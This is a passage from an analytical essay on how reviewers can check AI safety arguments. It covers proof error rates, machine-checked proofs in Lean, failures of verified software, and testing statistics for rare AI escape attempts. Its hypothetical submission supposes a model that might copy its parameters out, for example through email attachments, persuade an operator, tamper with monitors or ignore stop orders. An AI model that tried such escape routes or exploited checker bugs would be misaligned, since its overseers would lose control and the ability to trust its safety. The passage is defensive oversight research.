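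This case is a problem for Paul Christiano's argument that flaws are easier to confirm than to find. Although the subject has exact definitions and the critic was competent, one of the proof's authors took 15 years to accept the reported flaw. A critic who shows that a conclusion must be wrong without locating the mistake gives the reviewer a second long argument to check.

A new reader can sometimes quickly find what someone familiar with the argument has missed. On 20 November 2026 Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that was meant to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*. The Russian news report *Гипотезу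 Римана попытались доказать дважды с публикациями в один день* (2026) cites Vakil as saying that Conrad's view had been favourable so far.

About eight hours after the draft appeared, several people had reported problems they noticed with the help of AI models. The comparison is a little unfair to Conrad, because Masullo had not finished the draft. Page 522 contains a note to state and prove the main theorems. Vakil did not describe the reported problems or say whether the strategy could work.

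### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Computers had checked formal versions of some proofs. OpenAI warned that results without a formal version might contain errors.

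OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. One contained a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age (2026) that several of the revisions addressed mistakes that had invalidated results.

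Accounts differ on who found the sign error. OpenAI credits an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which draws on *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. Either way, the error got past whatever checks OpenAI made before publication.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722. This is not an estimate of how many contain errors, because nobody could have read 722 research papers in a day. One referee spending a working week on each would need about 15 years. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, and some to contain errors that may be serious.

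The sign error also shows how a single mistake can make several papers fail together. A reviewer who counted the three manuscripts as separate results would have been wrong about all three. The ten research papers in the invented submission could fail the same way if they share an assumption, and reading each paper carefully on its own might not reveal that shared assumption.

Several experts complained they could not follow the texts at all. Lee reports that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Another mathematician, Hector Pasten, thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than that description suggests. Finding the relevant papers also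 took effort. *« De la pure folie »* (2026) reports that some academics needed nearly an hour just for the table of contents and the abstracts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and considered seven relevant.

A proof that people cannot follow may still be correct and useful. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University considers dozens of the results remarkable. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that one of them, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, had simplified his own work. But he was not sure that anyone understood the proof even weeks later, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* article. Anyone who builds on such a result before someone has checked it is relying on the person or system that wrote it.

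Referees also use the quality of the writing to decide how much to trust a proof. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too, but that AI has made writing quality an unreliable signal because its proofs look convincing whether they are right or wrong. In a test called First Proof, 11 mathematicians set ten research problems whose solutions they had never published. AI systems available in early 2026 produced confidently worded proofs for all ten, and two passed expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI tried the same problems with a model still in training and, after consulting experts, thought at least six of its solutions were probably correct. Other mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six.

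### What makes checking more reliable

Lamport's remedy is to break a proof into numbered steps, break each of those into smaller steps, and continue until every statement at the lowest level is obvious. He then recommends going one level further, because authors tend to make mistakes in the steps they think are obvious. The added length is a disadvantage by the formula above. If an author replaces 1,000 steps with 5,000 smaller ones, the error rate per step has to fall from 0.5% to below 0.1% before the expected number of errors goes down. The rate often will fall that far, and reviewers should find more of the remaining errors because they no longer have to fill in missing reasoning.

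Breaking an argument up also lets several people share the reading, but it may leave nobody who understands the whole. Buzzard says this already happens with some papers by 20 authors, and he does not regard it as a problem. It could be a problem in a safety argument, because the person checking step 200 may take "operator" to mean a member of staff, while the person checking step 600 takes it to include an AI assistant. At least one reviewer should therefore check only that the parts fit together.

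Another approach is to have someone redo the work without seeing the first answer. In *Preventing human error*, Kimberly Barchard and Larry Pace (2011) had 195 students type data from paper forms into a computer. Some checked their entries against the forms by eye, while others typed everything twice and let the software flag differences. Those who checked by eye left about 30 times as many errors as those who typed everything twice, and did not do significantly better than students who made no check. Typing is much simpler than reasoning, but people who read an argument may face the same difficulty, because they tend to see what they expect to see.

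A reviewer can estimate what share of errors a colleague finds by planting some, as the *BMJ* studies did. Suppose the reviewer inserts 20 errors into a copy of the argument and the colleague finds 14. The best estimate of the detection rate is 70%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. Two independent reviewers would have a 23% chance of leaving no error in the invented argument if both had the lower rate, and a 93% chance if both had the higher rate. If the colleague found the same share of 200 planted errors, the range for that chance would narrow to between about 50% and 75%. The result also depends on whether the planted errors resemble real ones, because a reviewer who finds every reversed sign may still overlook a false assumption.

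Reviewers can also use the overlap between two independent reviews to estimate how many errors remain. If each reviewer finds four errors and three are the same, the estimated total is 4 × 4 ÷ 3, or about 5.3. Together they have found five distinct errors, which suggests that less than one is left. If some errors are invisible to both reviewers, the estimate will be too low and falsely reassuring.

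Limiting an argument's length leaves fewer places for errors and tires reviewers less. SmartBear, a company that sells code review software, studied 2,500 reviews at Cisco. It recommends reading no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes, because reviewers find fewer defects per line beyond those limits. The study could not directly measure what share of defects reviewers caught, because nobody knew how many the code contained. At five minutes a step, the invented argument would take each reviewer 56 sessions of 90 minutes.

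Cutting the argument to 100 steps would reduce the chance of an error getting past two independent reviewers from 36% to 4.4%. To reach 1 in 1,000, the developer would have to cut it to two steps. Shortening alone therefore cannot meet the target, and it does not help if the developer packs the same reasoning into fewer, larger steps.

### When the steps are judgements

Some steps in an alignment argument are like steps in a proof. For example, if the model can copy files only with an approved tool, and no approved tool can write to an outside machine, then the model cannot copy its parameters there. Other steps are judgements, such as "the test episodes are similar enough to the situations the model will meet after release". Reviewers may read such a sentence carefully, find nothing wrong with it, and still not know whether it is true.

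Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 steps are judgements and that each has a 99% chance of being right. Even if the other 950 steps are flawless, the chance that all the judgements are right is 0.99^50, or about 61%. To raise this figure, the reviewer would need better evidence for the judgements or an argument that depends on fewer of them, because finding slips in the reasoning would not change it.

Experts also disagree about judgements more than about deductions. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, gave 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of them, and one committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. Two committees may disagree about whether a paper is good enough without either having made a mistake. When two mathematicians disagree about a step, however, one of them can usually be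 shown the mistake, although Voevodsky's case was an exception.

Breaking down the argument still helps, because it separates the judgements from the deductions. The developer can label each judgement and list the evidence for it, so that reviewers can spend their time where it is most useful. But a large judgement does not always divide into easier ones. For example, "These results will carry over to a more capable model" might become ten statements about particular abilities, each as hard to confirm as the original.

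Independent checking transfers better to this problem. A second team could receive the claim and the evidence, but not the developer's argument, and write its own case for or against the claim. This is one of the few ways to find a situation the developer overlooked. If the second team reaches a different conclusion, the reviewer learns that the answer depends on who does the reasoning. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both teams would rely on the same ten papers and would probably have similar training.

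Planted errors work only when somebody knows the right answer, and for the most important judgements nobody does. The reviewer could use old cases instead. For example, a colleague could receive the evidence that was available before an earlier model was released, with the model's name removed, and predict how the model behaved afterwards. Many such cases would give a measured error rate for judgements of that type, but only for models that people have already observed in use. The reviewer would still have to judge how far that rate applies to a more capable model.

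## Checking a proof by machine

A computer can check deductions if the author writes them precisely enough, though judgements need people. The developer in the invented case had one theorem checked this way. A person checking 1,000 steps will almost certainly make a mistake somewhere, but a program that applies a few rules correctly can check a million steps as reliably as 1,000. The reviewer still has to check whether the program applies the rules correctly and whether the theorem it checked is the one the argument needs.

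### From statement to kernel

In the proof assistant Lean, a statement is a type, which is a description of what would count as a proof of it, and a proof is an object of that type. Take the statement "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true". A proof of "P and Q" is a pair, with a proof of P in first place and a proof of Q in second. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To prove the example, the author therefore needs a function that takes a pair and returns it in the opposite order:

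Statement: P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P

Proof term: fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩

The proof term is the complete proof, written as an object. Here h is the pair, and h.1 and h.2 are its first and second members. The kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, works through the term piece by piece. Since h proves "P and Q", h.2 proves Q and h.1 proves P. The new pair therefore proves "Q and P", and the whole function has the type the statement requires. If the author had forgotten to swap the members, the function would return a proof of "P and Q", and the kernel would reject it because the types differ.

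Nobody writes long proofs this way. People type short commands such as "simplify this expression", and a large program, the elaborator, works out the proof term. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains that the elaborator is huge and open to extension, while the kernel is small and only checks the result. A bug in the elaborator might produce a bad term, but the kernel should reject it. The 

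kernel runs the same check whether a person or a language model wrote the term. In *Lean*, notes from an MIT lecture, Subramanian (2026) describes the design as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms, and considers it a natural fit for mathematics done with AI.

Every proof starts from axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, uses three axioms. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists them by name. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets an author pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third makes related objects equal when an author groups them together, as when people treat 1/2 and 2/4 as the same number. Most mathematicians accept all three.

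### What the kernel leaves to the reviewer

An author can add further axioms, and could even declare a famous conjecture to be an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The kernel would accept this because the conclusion follows from the axiom, but it is easy to detect because Lean has a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem. noze also warns about the word "sorry", which lets an author leave a gap in a proof and build on it, and about commands that hand part of the work to the compiler. Using one of those commands means the reviewer has to trust far more code than the kernel.

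A machine-checked proof may prove the wrong statement. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide for people who think they have proved something important, points out that anyone can write a complicated formula, name it after the Riemann hypothesis and prove it, even though the formula means something else. An author can even redefine the whole numbers or their addition, so that a different theorem looks exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem. A reviewer therefore has to read the definitions behind a statement as well as the statement itself.

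Kernels can also have bugs. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020) reports that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, an older proof assistant. Lean has had bugs too, according to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Triggering such a bug usually takes an odd combination of features, so honest authors seldom do it. An AI system that tries millions of variations until the kernel accepts one is more likely to trigger a bug, whether or not it intends to cheat.

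The usual protection against kernel bugs is to run several kernels. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, lists kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and runs a site where anyone can submit another. When two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug. But some kernels are not fully independent of each other. Mario Carneiro, who wrote the kernel lean4lean, warns in its documentation that he derived it from the C++ kernel and that the two probably share some bugs.

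### The check of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from Claude, the company's AI model. He published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). At 400 lines an hour, one person would need more than 21 working years to read the code. Alpöge estimated that the same reasoning in ordinary language would fill over 250,000 pages, as Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos* reports.

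Less than a year earlier, Rute (2025) had complained on the Lean community's forum that nobody had given clear guidance on how to use Lean to verify an important or contentious theorem. Kevin Buzzard, the number theorist who looked through some of OpenAI's manuscripts, gave some of that guidance on 12 November. According to Xataka, he proposed checking four things in any such proof: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

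The Lean and Mathlib communities answered much the same questions in a joint statement on 21 November, and certified that both the theorem as stated and its proof were correct. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran further checks and published a log of them.

The statement was the easiest part to check, because Alpöge had not written it. He used a definition that was already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project it came from. The Mathlib version of the hypothesis fits on one line: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

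The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one. The exception for 1 stops that value from affecting the hypothesis. Specialists had examined details like this before there was any proof to accept or reject.

Sutherland next compiled all 175,187 files without an error. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that an independent rebuild on a machine with no network connection reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte proof file exactly. The rebuild confirms that the published source produces the file other people were checking, but it does not make the proof more likely to be valid.

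Two separate tools then compared the five main theorems with the statements they were meant to prove. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the tools ruled out the hypothesis having been replaced with an easier one. The axiom audit found only Lean's standard three, so nobody had added the hypothesis as an assumption. According to HeadTopics, Sutherland also tested the theorem's meaning by checking whether the proof yielded a statement known to be equivalent.

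The remaining question was whether the proof exploited a flaw in Lean. The official kernel accepted every file individually. The independent checkers nanoda and con-leche accepted the whole proof, which took nanoda about 28 minutes and con-leche just over three. The kernel lean4lean also accepted every file, although five of them first hit a limit on computing steps and passed only after Sutherland raised it. Hitting that limit does not suggest a fault in the proof.

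Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the checkers worked from an inert export, a file that contains the proof as plain data. Lean source files can run programs while they compile, which a hostile author could use to interfere with the check. A reviewer should insist on the same precaution for a proof that an AI system wrote.

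### How much confidence the checkers add

Some of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, but press accounts disagree about which. Mint names con-leche and con-ron, while ENTER.CO names nanoda and con-leche. Mint is probably right, because it quotes the joint statement at length and follows it more closely.

Proving a checker correct does not remove all doubt. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system like Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. Anyone who proves that a checker never accepts a false theorem must therefore assume something beyond Lean's own axioms. Without that assumption, they can only prove that the checker follows Lean's rules. Mathematicians have good reasons to trust those rules, but these reasons do not come from machine checking.

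Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* claims that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. This is nearly right, but it leaves out mistakes that every checker would share, such as a wrong definition in Mathlib or a contradiction in Lean's rules. Such mistakes are very unlikely for the Riemann hypothesis, because many people have used and examined Mathlib and Lean's rules for years.

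Experts still became much more confident. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99% certain before the results were in, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. He added that one has to be careful that a Lean check proves what one wants it to prove. Sutherland later put the chance of anything odd at "approximately zero". Within a weekend, this check gave more certainty than the 99% that the referees of the Kepler conjecture had reached after years of reading.

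iXBT.com's *Гипотеза Римана: появилось подтверждение проверки доказательства Claude* (2026) reports that on 22 November the official kernel had not yet finished replaying the whole exported file, and an end-to-end check was still running. The certified theorems cover the zeta function and a family of related functions named after Dirichlet, but none of the wider families to which mathematicians would like to extend the hypothesis.

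### A proof that nobody yet understands

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, unwire.hk reports. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof exceedingly likely to be correct but said no human understood it yet. Alpöge admits it relies on areas of mathematics he has not mastered. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

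Mathematicians may understand the proof fairly soon. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already circulated a draft that explains the methods. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* describes an encouraging precedent. In October, OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker statement related to the Riemann hypothesis, and within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page.

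Whether anyone understands the proof matters a good deal for a safety argument, though it hardly matters for the truth of the Riemann hypothesis. A theorem about an AI system rests on assumptions about the real world, and some of them will be slightly wrong. A reviewer who understands the proof can see which assumptions the conclusion depends on most and whether it would still hold if one of them were slightly wrong. If nobody understands the proof, the only way to find out may be to weaken the assumption and look for a new proof.

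### Flyspeck

Thomas Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to check his proof of the Kepler conjecture by machine, in January 2003 and finished it in August 2014. Alpöge and Claude spent about six weeks on their proof, including the Lean code. AI accounts for much of the difference, but Hales also started without a mature library, so his team had to formalise a lot of basic mathematics.

Flyspeck also had a weakness that the Riemann proof lacks. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2017), by Hales and 21 colleagues, describes the use of two proof assistants. HOL Light checked most of the argument, and Isabelle checked a long classification of the possible arrangements. The final theorem in HOL Light assumes the Isabelle result, which people translated by hand from one system to the other. The checks on numerical inequalities, which took about 5,000 processor-hours, also ran separately.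 Even if both kernels were perfect, the proof could still fail where these separately checked parts were combined.

A safety submission would look more like Flyspeck than like the Riemann proof. It might contain one theorem about the access controls, another about the operating system and a third about the network, and people would have to make sure that "approved machine" means the same thing in all three.

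### Where verified software has failed

Programmers have used proof assistants on real software for about two decades, so there is a record of what goes wrong afterwards. One of the best studies is *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), which tested compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a processor. Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues built a tool called Csmith that writes random C programs. They ran each program through several compilers and compared how the compiled versions behaved. If two versions behaved differently, at least one compiler had made a mistake. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs.

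One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve the meaning of a program. It still produced wrong code when tested with Csmith. The fault was in the front end, which reads the source code and which the proof did not yet cover. Yang and colleagues also found CompCert writing a number into an instruction that was too small to hold it. The developers' mathematical description of the processor had omitted the size limit, so the instruction was correct according to the proof. The assembler, a separate program, rejected the faulty code before it could run.

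Yang and colleagues tested the compiler with random programs from Csmith for about six years of processor time and found no wrong-code errors in the stages that the proof covered. Every other compiler they tested had failed in those stages. This is strong evidence for verification, because the random programs exercised both the proved and unproved parts.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) reached a similar result in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three systems that keep data consistent across several servers, and found 16 bugs:

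| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the system to the network, the disk and the operating system | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Protocols that the developers had proved correct | 0 |

In one of the systems, the network code could deliver the same message twice, but the verified part relied on each message arriving at most once. Some of the bugs made servers crash or return wrong answers to users.

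A tester quoted by jmason.ie (2026) used Claude and a tool that runs software on many unusual inputs to attack a file-compression program verified in Lean. The tester found two bugs. One let an attacker make the program unusable, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on and that the proofs assume to be correct.

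seL4 is a small operating-system kernel for critical equipment. (An operating system's kernel is its core and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) Gerwin Klein and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C match their specification. They were unusually clear about what they assumed, which was the correctness of the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof work uncovered another 144. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program, which removed the need to assume that the compiler was correct.

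The seL4 proof assumes that the processor works as described. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let ordinary programs read memory reserved for the operating system. The proof remained valid under its assumption, but the developers still had to add a defence against the attack.

Most of the faults in these cases were in things no one had proved. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with the assumptions behind a verified system and let the proof assistant's kernel check the proof.

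### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove safety properties of whole AI systems as they act in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known version of this proposal, which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect what happens outside it. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

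The certificate may give a probability instead of certainty. Suppose it proves that the chance of harm is at most ε if the world model is accurate, and let δ be the chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. Then:

chance of harm ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1 in 20, the total could be as high as about 5%, and a better proof would hardly lower it. The proposal therefore depends mostly on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a scale that runs from no explicit model to a model shown to be consistent with fundamental physics.

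To support the claim that a model will not escape, a full world model would have to include the servers, the network, the tools and the operators. It would have to predict, for example, whether a tired operator could be talked into copying a file to an outside machine, which no mathematical theory does well.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof gives strong guarantees only about systems of symbols with complete rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no such rules for the situations that worry people most. Even with perfect rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Proving that a new molecule cannot harm anyone, for example, would require data on the state of every body the molecule might enter. Dickson is puzzled that advocates of formal verification mostly dismiss limits that working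 engineers have known about for decades.

Defenders reply that a world model can be useful without being complete, because it can give safe limits instead of exact predictions. An engineer who knows that a vehicle always stops within 15 metres can prove that it will not hit a wall 20 metres away, without modelling the brakes in detail. Verified controllers for aircraft and trains already rely on such limits. If observations later fall outside the limits, the system can switch to a simpler controller.

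Another reply is to restrict what the AI does. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose that powerful AI systems should write programs together with proofs that the programs meet human specifications. People would run only programs whose proofs pass a simple checker, so they would not need to trust the AI that wrote them.

These replies work best where someone can state a reliable limit. An engineer can measure a car's braking distance, for example, but not the longest time a person will resist persuasion. A system restricted to checkable outputs also does less than the general-purpose assistants companies now sell.

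Writing long formal proofs used to be so slow that Tegmark and Omohundro's approach looked impractical, but AI has now written the 17-million-line Riemann proof in weeks. However, the mathematicians started with a one-line statement that experts had already agreed on. Researchers who want to prove that an AI system is safe have no such statement, and AI's skill at writing proofs does not provide one.

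### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

Researchers can also prove properties of a neural network without describing the world around it. Most tools do this by calculating bounds on each unit's output. For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and adds the outputs of two units. The first unit outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The second outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so adding these bounds shows that the sum is at most 2.

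If the safety limit is 1.5, this bound is too loose to prove that the network stays within it. The tool then splits the problem into two cases, one where x is negative and one where it is not. In each case one unit outputs 0, so the sum is at most 1, which is within the limit. In a large network the bounds get looser with every layer, and the tool may need an enormous number of splits.

The program α,β-CROWN combines fast bounds with splitting, and won the field's annual competition each year from 2021 to 2025. The competition's problems have included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the properties to be proved are modest. A typical one is that no very small change to a particular picture will alter the label the network gives it, and a different picture needs a new proof.

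Transformers are harder to verify. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved lower limits on the accuracy of very small transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. The simplest proof runs the model on every possible input, which quickly becomes impossible as the list of numbers gets longer. Gross and colleagues found shorter proofs by first working out how the model does the task, and understanding it better allowed them to shorten the proofs further. But some of the model's internal calculations looked like noise, and the allowances for this noise added up until the guarantee became weak.

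A frontier language model is vastly larger, and no developer can currently prove that one will not try to escape. The theorem in the invented submission therefore has to be about the software around the model.

### The theorem in the invented submission

Suppose the developer's theorem is that no sequence of commands can put a copy of the AI's parameters on a machine outside the approved list. The theorem is about a mathematical model that records which machine holds which files and who has permission to do what. Every command from the AI passes through a small program called the gate, which allows only certain commands.

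The proof first shows that all copies start on approved machines. It then shows that if all copies are on approved machines, they still are after any command that the gate allows. It follows that no sequence of commands can break the rule, whatever the AI wants and however clever it is, whereas the test episodes cover only 10,000 runs.

The reviewer can compare the theorem with the checkable version of the claim, which lists what the AI must not do for 12 months after release.

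| Part of the claim | What the theorem contributes |
|---|---|
| No copy of its parameters outside the approved machines | Rules this out, provided the real system matches the mathematical model |
| No second copy of itself running on an outside machine | Follows only if running a copy there requires the parameters to be there |
| No use of passwords that no operator gave it | Nothing, because the mathematical model does not record passwords |
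| No changes to its logs, monitors or permissions | Nothing yet, but the developer could extend the mathematical model and prove this too |
| No new action more than ten seconds after a stop order | Nothing, because the mathematical model has no clock |
| No attempt at any of these, even a blocked one | Nothing, because the theorem is about what commands can do, not which ones the AI tries |

The reviewer should ask for the same checks the Riemann proof received. The developer's theorem is probably short enough for every available kernel to check in seconds. Comparing the statements is harder, because no expert community had agreed on a definition of "approved machine" before the developer needed one. Someone independent should write the statement before seeing the developer's version.

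Reviewers must still check that the mathematical model matches the real system. Suppose one of the approved tools sends email, and the model treats an email as text that a person reads. If the real tool also accepts attachments, the AI could use them to send its parameters out in pieces. The theorem would still be valid, but it would not apply to the tool the developer actually uses.

Suppose a hand-written proof has a 5% chance of a fatal error, and there is a 2% chance that the real system has a route out that the mathematical model omits. Machine checking might reduce the 5% to one in a million. The chance that this part of the argument fails would then drop from about 7% to about 2%, which is still 20 times the reviewer's target for the whole claim. To reduce it further, somebody has to look for the missing route in the real system.

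## What testing can and cannot show

The theorem in the invented submission does not cover whether the model will try to escape. The only direct evidence on this is that the model made no attempt in 10,000 test episodes. A clean record puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit is higher than most people expect.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the model tries to escape in any one episode. If the episodes are independent, the chance of n episodes without an attempt is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out is the 95% upper bound, which satisfies:

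(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a model makes no escape attempts in 10,000 test episodes, the 95% upper bound on its rate of attempts is about 3 in 10,000. A model at that bound would try to escape about 300,000 times over a billion uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 10,000 episodes are too few to show it.

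The bound means that a model with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests, not that p has a 95% chance of being below it. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, as Ladkin (2015) explains in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. The times in the table are calculated for ten-minute episodes, with the developer running 1,000 at once.

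| Failure rate to rule out | Clean episodes, 95% confidence | Clean episodes, 99% confidence | Testing time, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 57 years |

The developer's claim is stricter than any of these rates, because a single attempt in 12 months would make it false. If people use the model a billion times in that period, the rate must be below one in a trillion to keep the chance of any attempt below 1 in 1,000. Ruling out a higher rate would take 3 trillion clean episodes, or about 57,000 years on the same machines.

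These figures also assume that nothing goes wrong during the test. One attempt in 10,000 episodes would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000. If the developer then retrained the model, the count of test episodes would restart from zero, because the retrained model is a different system. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) compares a program that runs for 10,000 hours without failing with one that fails ten times and has all ten defects fixed. Neither program has any known defects at the end, but the second will probably fail again.

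### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did, because their limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that is allowed at most a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Engineers would wait an average of more than a million years to see a failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

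Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was fixed and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that the majority produce. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Feasible tests may not reveal this, because two versions might fail together 1,000 times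 as often as expected and still run for 100 years without a joint failure. A developer who uses one AI model to catch another's escape attempts faces the same problem, since both models may have the same blind spots.

The argument has an exception for systems that rarely have to act and are quick to test. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing drop to 16 days.

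One part of the invented claim is of this kind: that the model starts no new action more than ten seconds after a stop order. If operators give one stop order a day, the model may disobey at most 1 order in 365,000 for the chance of a violation during the year to stay below 1 in 1,000. Showing this takes about 1.1 million tests without a violation. At one minute per test, 1,000 machines could finish them in about 18 hours. The tests would have to cover everything the model might be doing when an order arrives.

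### What a clean record adds to earlier beliefs

The rule of three ignores whatever the reviewer believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, include it with the Bayesian method, in which a person starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence comes in. For someone who begins by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, t₀ hours without a failure lead to this forecast:

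chance of a further t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Nearly the same formula applies to episodes. After 10,000 episodes without an attempt, the model in the invented case has an even chance of completing another 10,000 without one, and about a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing a billion more.

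A reviewer who starts out confident gets a more favorable forecast, but most of the confidence comes from the starting belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer wants to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours. The engineer would have to put that chance at about 46% before the test, which then raises it by four percentage points.

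Experience with similar systems could justify a strong starting belief, but there is rarely enough of it. If a method has succeeded all n times it was tried, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer whose first eight models all behaved well, the chance that the ninth will too is 90% by this formula.

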